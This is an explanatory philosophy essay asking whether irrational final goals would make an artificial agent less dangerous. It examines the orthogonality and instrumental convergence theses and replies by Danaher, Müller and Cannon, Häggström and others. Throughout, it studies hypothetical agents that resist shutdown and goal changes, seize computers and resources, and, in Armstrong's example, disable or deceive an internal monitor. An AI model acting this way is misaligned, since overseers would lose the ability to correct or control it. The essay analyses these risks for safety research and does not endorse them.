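# Would irrational final goals make an artificial agent less dangerous?

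## Final goals, planning skill and the ways a goal can be faulted

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses its actions to bring about some goal. Much philosophical writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns agents that plan far better than people do and have goals no person would endorse. Some philosophers also hold that a goal can be irrational in itself, however skilfully an agent pursues it, for example because it is pointless or draws an arbitrary line. Would an agent with an irrational goal also be worse at getting things done, and so less of a threat? Answering this requires some terms from the theory of rationality, because "rational" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and a clear account of what "getting things done" covers.

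### Final goals and the means to them

An agent pursues a final goal, or end, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) gives the example of a thirsty person who wants water, and wants to turn a tap only because water comes out of it. The distinction depends on how the desires relate now, whatever their history. If someone comes to associate taps with cool drinks so strongly that she wants to turn them for no further reason, she has acquired a new final goal.

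The standard example in writing on AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it buys steel or improves its own software, it does so to make more paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses these goals to discourage readers from assuming that machines have human motives. Human personalities seem very different to humans, but they are similar compared with the full range of possible minds, and an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury or reputation. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with one of these simple goals than one with human-like values.

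From this he draws the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent of almost any degree of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends one has. With this definition he can set aside the dispute over whether ends can be irrational.

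The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a very intelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The thesis also has exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper in defence of the thesis, concedes that it is false if taken literally and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal does not refer to the agent's own intelligence and is not so complex that the agent can hardly function, as would happen if it took five years each time it checked its goal.

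Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, concerns means. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. Survival is the clearest example, because an agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal. It therefore has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to resist changes to its final goal, because a future version of itself with a different goal would not pursue the current one. Bostrom extends the list to better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He allows for exceptions here too. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces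 rivals as strong as itself.

The worry about catastrophe comes from combining the two theses. An AI that cares only about the digits of pi has no hostility toward people, but in many situations it would have a reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. Bostrom argues that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

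### Whether reason can judge an end

*General purpose intelligence* compares the orthogonality thesis to a much older claim about reason and morality, from David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where the passions include desires as well as emotions. He argues that reason deals in truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being some way, but a passion such as thirst doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false or contrary to reason. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...".

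Hume admits two loose senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not produce the end. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it is not. Hume insists that even in these cases the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion.

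Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that reason can criticize means but not ends, though it is doubtful that Hume held exactly that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), many interpreters take him to be more radical, because if only beliefs can offend against reason, a bad choice of means cannot. Modern Humeans usually keep the requirement to take the means to one's ends. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) connect the Humean position with the view that the world contains no objective values against which to measure an end. They also see a difficulty in the position, because the requirement to take the means is itself an objective norm, binding on people whether or not they wish to comply, and it is not obvious why Humeans should keep that norm when they reject all the others.

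Immanuel Kant took the opposing view that being rational requires obeying the moral law as well as choosing means competently. More recently, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) replied that Hume treated reasoning as though it concerned only beliefs, when there are also reasons for acting. Parfit argues that a person's reason for acting is usually some feature of the thing she wants. She reads a book because it is witty, and the fact that she wants to read it adds little. So if a thing is in no respect worth wanting, the desire for it provides no reason to act, and Parfit is willing to call that desire irrational. His example is a person who wants to be in great pain at some future time, knowing that he will not enjoy it, feel less guilty for it or benefit in any other way. Parfit uses "irrational" in a broad and fairly mild sense, to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of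 degree.

Hubin defends an amended Humean view. He agrees with Parfit that an action can be irrational without resting on a false belief, as when a gambler bets as if successive events were connected while knowing they are independent. But he denies that ends can be irrational in the same way. He holds that any basic desire that is logically possible to satisfy gives its owner some reason to act, and can be criticized only for getting in the way of other things she wants.

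Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* distinguishes two standards used in these disputes. Substantive rationality means responding to the reasons there are. A person who stakes her life savings on a horse race fails this standard because there are strong reasons against doing so, even if the plan conflicts with nothing else in her mind. By the same standard, some final goals are irrational however well an agent pursues them. Structural rationality, or coherence, concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. Someone is structurally irrational if she intends to buy groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, and does not intend to get on her bike. An observer can tell this without knowing whether the groceries matter or whether the belief is true.

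An agent can be coherent and still fail a substantive standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere perfectly, but anyone who judges ends by independent values will say that he ought not to press it. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, most Humeans and Kantians accept requirements of coherence, so they disagree mainly about substantive standards. Philosophers also dispute the distinction itself. Some reserve the word "rationality" for coherence, and others try to reduce one standard to the other.

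### The faults alleged against ends

Philosophers criticize ends on different grounds. The best-known charge is arbitrariness, which Parfit brings against an imaginary man who does not mind the prospect of agony so long as it falls on a future Tuesday. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post on Parfit's cases, describes such a preference as ad hoc and as failing to treat like cases alike. The table lists this charge with four others. A criticizable end is a final goal that fails some proposed standard, substantive or structural, whether or not the standard is correct.

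| Alleged fault | The complaint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary distinctions | The goal treats similar cases differently for no reason | Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about others only if they are within a mile |
| Pointlessness | Nothing about the object makes it worth wanting | Wanting future pain that brings no benefit of any kind |
| Dependence on a false belief | The goal would lapse if the agent learned the facts | Hume's fruit, which a man wants for a flavour it lacks |
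| Self-defeat | Pursuing the goal destroys the ability to pursue it | Bostrom's mind with an urgent desire to be stupid |
| Incoherence | The agent's preferences conflict with one another | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X |

Pointlessness is plainly a substantive complaint, while incoherence is a structural one. Circular preferences also expose an agent to money pumps, in which a series of trades it finds individually acceptable leaves it with a sure loss. Arbitrariness is harder to place because it looks like a complaint about what someone cares about, yet the blog post also calls a set of desires without the Tuesday exception "more coherent".

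Hubin observes that, in Hume's sense, only desires that derive from other desires can be faulted for resting on a false belief, so final goals cannot. In his example, someone wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. If the belief is corrected, he loses that desire but still wants to stay safe. A broader version of the criticism, which Hubin attributes to Richard Brandt, also applies to final goals, because it covers any desire that would not survive a vivid and repeated awareness of the relevant facts. An agent with a false belief may still be rational. Parfit (2001) imagines a guest who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump.

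### Two measures of effectiveness

The claim that a fault in a final goal makes an agent "less effective" could mean that it reduces the agent's goal attainment or that it reduces its power to affect the world. Goal attainment is how far an agent achieves its own goal with given resources. Power to affect the world is how much an agent can change its surroundings, whether or not the changes advance its goal. *General purpose intelligence* uses a measure close to goal attainment when it equates intelligence with efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, regardless of what goes on inside the system.

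For many goals, an agent's success and its power to change its surroundings increase together, because better plans and more resources help with both. But a sea squirt, for example, meets its modest needs well even though it can change almost nothing around it. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom mentions the animal to illustrate how an agent may need less intelligence once its situation changes.

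The opposite case matters more for safety. Suppose an agent's final goal is to square the circle, which means using a compass and straightedge to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible. The agent's goal attainment will therefore stay at zero whatever it does, but its power could still be enormous. More computers allow a longer search, so it has the same motive as the paperclip maximizer to take over every machine within reach and to stop anyone from switching it off.

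Hubin discusses a close parallel, a person who wants to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, is unprovable. Nothing she does is in fact a means to her end, but her beliefs give her a good reason to try, and a further reason to use whichever method she thinks most promising. Her beliefs are therefore a better guide than the facts to what she will do. The circle-squarer differs in that its task is publicly known to be impossible. If it were certain that the proof of impossibility was sound, it would see no action as more promising than any other, and we could not predict what it would do from its goal alone. The example therefore assumes that the agent has some doubt, perhaps very small, about the proof.

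The people nearby are no safer because the project is futile. The agent would harm them by seizing computers and electricity and by how it treats anyone in its way, and both depend on its power to affect the world. A fault in an agent's final goal therefore makes the agent safer only if it reduces that power, for instance by making its predictions and plans worse or by leaving it with less use for resources.

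A hopeless goal could even make an agent more dangerous. Bostrom considers an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, but each check would be worth much less to it than the last, and a small disadvantage might be enough to make it stop. The circle-squarer never has a finished product to check. If it cares about nothing else, a remote chance of success is enough to keep it searching, and it could end up controlling far more resources than an agent with an achievable goal.

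## The reply that the thesis is about intelligence, not rationality

In the 2012 paper where he states the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom answers the objection that some goals are irrational by saying that the thesis is about how goals relate to intelligence, not rationality. Defenders of the thesis still rely on this reply. It also seems to settle the question of safety, since an agent can plan brilliantly even when its goal is foolish.

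### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept, which includes a verdict on what an agent wants. His example is Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on whether this indifference is irrational. He asks readers to agree only that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent", because he could predict, plan and choose means faultlessly while lacking some sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality requires. Similarly, an agent could plan impeccably while lacking the faculty needed to understand objective moral facts, even if such facts exist, any fully rational agent would understand them, and anyone who understood them would act on them.

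He focuses on planning skill because he wants to work out what different kinds of system would do, and he thinks it is the most relevant concept for that purpose. Whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable may matter in other ways, but he warns that we should not overlook systems that fail these standards and still "exert strong influence on the world".

Planning skill also makes one kind of prediction easier. Bostrom says an observer could forecast what a superintelligent agent will want from the goal its designers succeeded in giving it, the human mind it was copied from, or the means that would serve almost any goal. The last method becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a better planner is more likely to recognize the means that would help, though it may pursue them in ways nobody has thought of. Learning that philosophers consider the agent's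 goal pointless would not change this forecast, unless it were also a sign that the agent plans badly.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), relates Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to an older difference between philosophers and economists over rationality. A philosopher might call someone irrational for greatly desiring to count all the blades of grass in the world. An economist would usually ask only whether that person has a logical ranking of motives and acts on it. Danaher puts Bostrom closer to the economists, except that Bostrom also requires great skill in getting what one wants, which presumably includes forming reasonably true beliefs about the world.

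In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong goes further and prefers "efficiency", because he thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He treats "superintelligence" as another name for a "superefficient algorithm". The choice of words affects what sounds plausible. Many people could believe that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but Armstrong finds it ridiculous to suppose that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He borrows a question from an online commentator, who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

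But "efficiency" cannot mean only success at the agent's own goal, because then an agent whose goal is to square the circle would count as stupid. Armstrong accepts that an intelligent agent could have the logically impossible goal of disproving a basic rule of logic. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes the relevant ability as the ability to attain arbitrary goals. By that measure, an agent's skill includes how well it could pursue goals it does not have.

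### The reply as an argument about safety

Bostrom's own conclusion is that odd preferences do not refute the orthogonality thesis. To show that irrational goals make no difference to safety, the reply has to support a longer argument:

1. What an agent can do depends on its planning skill and its resources.
2. A substantive standard of rationality judges the agent's ends and leaves its planning skill unchanged.
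3. So an agent that fails the standard is no less dangerous for failing it.

The claim about skill and resources is a reasonable approximation. Since danger depends on motive as well as ability, the conclusion also assumes that the fault does not give the agent less reason to seize resources. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that planning skill stays the same, and that claim is ambiguous.

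Judging an agent irrational doesn't reduce what it can do, just as a doctor's disapproval of a sprinter's smoking doesn't slow her down. But whatever makes the agent irrational may reduce what it can do, as damage to the sprinter's lungs may slow her down. If premise (2) means only that the judgment itself takes away no skill, it is true but almost trivial. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that whatever makes the agent irrational doesn't also make it less capable.

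The definition of intelligence cannot establish this stronger claim. The definition of running speed doesn't mention smoking, so we can conceive of a heavy smoker who outruns everyone, but smoking may still make people slower. Similarly, if intelligence is defined as planning skill, we can conceive of a superb planner with a pointless goal. Whether faulty goals come with worse planning depends on how minds actually work, and the answer might differ between kinds of mind and kinds of fault.

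Bostrom's wording is more cautious than the argument needs. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post on his phrasing, points out that he says only that the odd agent *could* have impeccable instrumental rationality, which leaves open that it might not. "Could" is enough for a thesis about which agents are possible, but people who worry about safety want to know about the agents that somebody might actually build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds a similar ambiguity in Armstrong, who first argues that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist and then that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. The post interprets him as meaning that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but says readers will naturally take him to mean that intelligence is about equally likely to accompany any set of motives.

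Recent work still conflates the two claims. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which proposes a separate "wisdom layer" for AI systems, adopts Bostrom's point that intelligence and goals are logically independent. It also claims that when a system never evaluates whether its goal is worth optimizing, "the intelligence is unimpaired". That may be true, but logical independence shows only that it is possible.

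*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the factual claim. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This is the right sort of objection because it concerns how minds become intelligent rather than what the word means. But nobody has to produce an AI by natural selection, so a critic would need to show that intelligence in machines also depends on values. Even then, the values it requires might not have to be sensible.

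### The charge of winning by definition

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), Danaher makes the best-known complaint about the reply. He observes that once "orthogonal" means "able to vary independently", the thesis depends on whether intelligence and goals really do vary independently. Bostrom gives no formal argument that they do and instead answers objections. When a critic objects that no intelligent, rational agent could sustain certain preferences, Bostrom appeals to his definition of "intelligence", which Danaher calls "a dubious definitional game".

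If the complaint is only that Bostrom chose a convenient meaning of "intelligence", it has little force. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, points out that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures for capturing a star's energy), it makes no practical difference whether anyone calls it intelligent or its ends reasonable. Paperclip maximizers would be equally powerful whether or not a definition of "intelligence" included them, so neither side can support its view of the danger by choosing a definition.

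Danaher's better complaint is his suspicion that anyone very skilled at prediction and planning would be unable to stay indifferent to future Tuesdays. This is a claim about intelligence in Bostrom's own sense, so Bostrom cannot answer it by repeating his definition. But Danaher hardly supports it. He suggests that the indifference might conflict with the agent's other desires, its beliefs about its future existence, or some principle of choice that requires concern for one's future self. He admits that he has no idea whether a superintelligent machine could have such a preference, and doubts that anyone will know until somebody builds one.

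Danaher finds one more of Bostrom's replies circular. The objection in this case is that more intelligent agents have truer beliefs, including moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs motivate, so a very intelligent agent could not keep certain goals. Bostrom offers three answers that do not rely on Hume:

- A strong enough standing desire could override whatever the belief motivates.
- High intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs with it.
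- A system might be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs or desires, provided that someone could build it to pursue any given goal.

As Danaher says, the proviso in the last answer does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis. The other two answers at least describe how an intelligent agent could keep a bad goal. Danaher doubts the answer about overriding desires, because he thinks a moral belief would give the agent a decisive reason to act.

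"Intelligence" may also change meaning during the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of cognitive effectiveness, and skill at planning. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a system that matched them at every cognitive task could ask this too. Müller and Cannon, whose objection Dung discusses, argue that the case for catastrophe needs a sense of "intelligence" in which the thesis is false. A defender of the thesis can avoid the ambiguity by using the word to mean planning skill throughout, but must then give a reason to think that irrational goals leave that skill intact.

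Danaher does not conclude that AI is safe. In 2012 he thought the argument for danger might survive the failure of the orthogonality thesis, because that argument relies on agents converging on the same means. Much would depend on whether very intelligent agents also converged on true moral beliefs, which might make them friendly, or on nihilism, in which case they could do almost anything. By 2014 he was recommending that people proceed "as if" the thesis were true, because of the uncertainty and the stakes.

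### Reasons to think the skill survives

The factual claim has some support that does not depend on definitions. An Arbital entry describes a case in which aliens offer humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out which policies produce the most paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. The entry concludes that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally capable agent that someone pays to make them.

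Arbital presents this as an empirical claim and describes what would refute it. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a defect in its self-reflection kept it from realizing how pointless they are, and that defect might also limit its intelligence. The paid agent would have no such defect and could plan better than the agent that wants paperclips. The aliens' offer therefore shows that paperclips are no harder to plan for than anything else, but not that an agent can have paperclips as its final goal without weakening its other abilities.

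Armstrong uses a similar case. Someone with a gun to her head may work very hard at whatever the gunman demands, and the gun does not make her any less intelligent. But her final goal, staying alive, is an ordinary one, so the case has the same limitation. Armstrong tries to remove it by combining hostage and gunman in a single program. A simple component measures progress toward an arbitrary goal and punishes a cleverer component when progress is poor, so the program as a whole works for the arbitrary goal. It would do so reliably only as long as the cleverer component could not disable or deceive the simple one, as a resourceful hostage would try to do to the gunman.

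Armstrong's strongest argument concerns an Oracle, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to an AI of merely human ability with any goal. That AI would use the Oracle to predict the result of each available action, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks that some goals rule out superintelligence must therefore hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or that nobody could connect it to an agent with those goals. Armstrong thinks it would be very strange if the ability to predict the results of one's own actions, which every superintelligence must have, were available only for certain goals.

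Dung argues that a critic must show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having, or learning, certain abilities. He offers evidence against this from existing systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward that its designers specify. Designers can use almost any reward, as long as it does not come too rarely. Some systems playing video games have found ways to score points by moving in circles indefinitely, which takes skill but is quite meaningless. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train the ability to handle many complex tasks in the real world, and he notes that it is harder to say what the final goal is for systems trained in other ways.

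### The exceptions Bostrom grants

Bostrom mentions a further constraint on his thesis, besides the limits of memory and the mind that wants to be stupid. To belong to an agent, a set of motives may have to be integrated with its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares his successive versions of this passage. In 2012 he called the constraints "weak", but in the 2014 book he dropped the word and wrote that "some qualifications could be added". The essay argues that the qualifications defeat his basic point, because countless goals are too complex for countless minds and many others undermine themselves.

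Even if the essay is right, these exceptions do not separate rational goals from irrational ones. Calculating pi forever is pointless by most standards but simple enough for almost any system, while a wise and humane goal might be too complicated for many. Only the self-defeating goals are both exceptions to the thesis and goals that philosophers would fault. Danaher asks whether some goals might be impossible at high levels of intelligence if others are impossible at low levels. They might be, but a simple system cannot have a complicated goal because it lacks the memory, and greater intelligence usually removes that obstacle. Someone who thinks that great intelligence excludes trivial goals has to identify a different obstacle.

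Bostrom also concedes, in parentheses, that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He means that an agent with gaps in its competence may still be formidable, but his remark also leaves open the possibility that a fault in an agent's final goals could come with such a gap. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that the effect of a gap depends on the goal. An agent with no grasp of morality would be worse at predicting what people will do in unfamiliar social situations, and so worse at plans that rely on those predictions, but it could still count grains of sand just as well. Even on the post's account, the gap would not matter to an agent so powerful that human reactions were irrelevant to it. It may not matter much to a weaker agent either, because predicting people requires knowing what they believe about right and wrong, and an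 agent could know that without judging whether those beliefs are correct.

### Three ways the premise could fail

A fault in an agent's ends could come with a loss of planning skill by at least three routes.

Judging ends and planning means might depend on the same ability. An agent that could not tell that its final goal was worthless might then also fail to notice when an intermediate step wasted effort. If so, agents with irrational ends should plan badly even on tasks unrelated to those ends. Armstrong's Oracle is most useful against this possibility, because the agent would get its predictions from a separate system that does not share the fault.

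An agent could plan well and still be hampered by its goal, which might use up time, memory or attention, or require the agent to damage its own abilities. An Oracle would not help an agent that needed years to check what its goal was. The burden would vary greatly from goal to goal, and an agent might be able to reduce it. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to discard part of its goal when storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

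An arbitrary goal might conflict with the agent's other preferences, so that the agent undid its own work or fell into a money pump. How much the agent would lose depends on its surroundings. Bostrom similarly points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a shrewd bookmaker, but loses little if it never bets or expects not to meet such a bookmaker. Better predictions would not prevent the losses that conflicting preferences do cause, because an agent with circular preferences may know exactly what it will receive in each trade and still accept every one.

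## Whether judging ends and planning means are one ability

An irrational final goal could be a sign of poor planning if judging ends and planning means depend on the same ability. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) defend the closely related claim that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to question its goals.

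### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument for catastrophe from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which could mean human extinction. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise (1) it means general intelligence, the full range of human abilities, which a superintelligent system would have to a much greater degree. In premise (2) it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, which is Bostrom's definition. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. They add that counting instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence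 doesn't help, because premise (2) would then be true only of that part.

They set out the problem in a small table, which shows whether each kind of intelligence fits with each claim:

| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

Müller and Cannon raise two doubts about the argument, and a defender could repair it by answering either one. They doubt that general intelligence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, and a superintelligent system should be at least as able to do this.

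Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for existential risk, because a program can play superb chess without knowing anything about the world beyond the board. In a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it realizes that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play. To realize this, it has to consider its situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, and they see no reason why an agent that can do it could not also step back from its final goal.

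They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. Every goal she reconsiders is a means to victory, so an agent could have all her flexibility and still be unable to judge a final goal. The same is true of their adult who lets a child win at chess, since she already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. In both examples people rank some goals by reference to others, and neither example shows anyone judging a goal that serves nothing further, which is the ability in dispute.

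Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### What a Go-playing machine could think

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument draws an arbitrary line between the thoughts an artificial agent can have and those it can't. Their example is AlphaGo+++, an imagined, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They list four thoughts the argument allows it to have, which are that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. They also list ten thoughts the argument supposedly rules out, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and so should be avoided,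 that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

A good planner would need some of the ten thoughts. A machine trying to dominate the world would have to know that stabbing people hurts them, if only to predict how they would respond. The thought about consistency would also be useful, because inconsistent goals could lead the machine to undo its own work. The dispute is about the remaining thoughts, which are judgments that one thing is better or more important than another.

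The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in two senses. The agent may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. By definition, a superintelligent machine can consider anything that people can. But intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go-player may likewise reject the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility". If it cares only about winning at Go, it takes negative utility to mean fewer wins. Killing everyone while winning just as often would then have zero utility, so the claim would be false.

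Häggström expects readers to object that value words need not depend on the agent's own goal. He therefore considers two definitions of negative utility that do not: leading to more violations of the Ten Commandments, and reducing the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The Go-player could work out that killing everyone has negative utility in both senses, but he thinks it would respond "Yes, but so what" and return to its plans.

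This leaves the possibility that some goals are objectively worth pursuing, whatever anyone wants. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that his reply would fail if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and that compelled anyone who knew it to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The part about learning concerns ability. If it were true, a machine that could not discover the moral truth would not be fully intelligent, though it might still plan well.

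Häggström also rejects the division between two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and he proposes to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips; if it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximizer examines its final goal and gives it up because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

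Häggström's reply answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence", because the catastrophe requires only reasoning in the service of a goal. But the reply doesn't settle whether the ability to judge ends can be separated from the ability to plan means, since all reasoning may use the same tools.

### The argument from science

Suppose a physicist proposes that metals expand when heated, except on Tuesdays. Her colleagues would dismiss the theory without an experiment, because they see no way the day of the week could affect a metal. Any agent that hopes to invent new technology must be able to do the same, since countless theories with arbitrary exceptions fit any set of observations. This requires a general ability to notice when two cases differ only in ways that don't matter, so the agent should also notice arbitrary distinctions when it examines its own goals.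 If it doesn't, it probably misses them elsewhere too, which will make its science and its plans worse.

This is a better argument than the claim that intelligent beings are bound to discover morality. It doesn't assume that moral facts exist, and it rests on a skill that a dangerous agent could hardly do without. But it works better against arbitrary goals than against pointless ones. A planner must notice when a step is pointless, but it can do so by checking whether the step helps it reach its final goal, without judging whether that goal has a point.

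The philosopher Peter Railton connects the two abilities through learning. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton raises the possibility that this capacity shares a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If so, ethical responsiveness would be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Dung reports that Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from humans, and a single cause could damage two abilities even if neither depended on the other. Dung also notes that the hypothesis would make a superintelligence without moral abilities unlikely, but not impossible.

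At least in principle, an agent can reject arbitrary theories without judging its goals. *General purpose intelligence* cites AIXI, an idealized agent that can't be built because it would need unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every theory of its surroundings that can be written as a computer program, and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program. If it takes 20 extra bits to state an exception for Tuesdays, the theory with the exception starts with about a millionth (2<sup>−20</sup>) of the weight of its simpler rival. But AIXI's reward comes from outside, and Müller and Cannon accept that the formalism gives AIXI no way to revise it. If the reward had a Tuesday exception, AIXI would at first think this very improbable, but after enough Tuesdays it would be convinced and would plan around the exception perfectly.

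### A blogger's version and the replies

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, to defend the connection between judging ends and planning means. He is about 85 per cent confident in moral realism and about 50 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis. He considers instrumental rationality part of general rationality, so an AI that was rational only about means would surprise him as much as one that was rational about everything except black holes. He also points out that people evolved to reproduce, yet their general reasoning let them see that Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational.

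His other main argument is that an AI able to take over the world could discover moral truths, since it would surely know other truths that nobody can observe, such as those of calculus and the fact that there can be no married bachelors. He gives little weight to our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, because we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the comments that intelligence corresponds roughly to procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, while recognizing what is worth pursuing is closer to wisdom. He compared the space of possible beliefs to a giant spider's web whose many clusters are each a coherent set of views. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand toward greater coherence, but if nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others, most starting points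 may never lead to it.

Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp deep new truths, including ones about what is possible or necessary. Chappell suspected that mistakes about necessity might turn out to be incoherent, whereas false moral views do not seem to be. If he is right, the analogy with mathematics fails in an important respect. A mathematical mistake can lead to a contradiction or a collapsed bridge, which gives a planner reason to correct it. An agent that counts sand grains for their own sake need not run into such a contradiction or practical failure.

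A LessWrong commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* made a similar point by comparing moral assumptions to Euclid's parallel postulate. The postulate seemed self-evident for centuries, but there turned out to be coherent geometries without it. An intelligent being that didn't assume happiness or sentience is good might have a coherent morality that people would consider evil. Still, it took intelligence to see that the postulate was optional, and a superintelligent agent could presumably see that its own starting assumptions were optional too.

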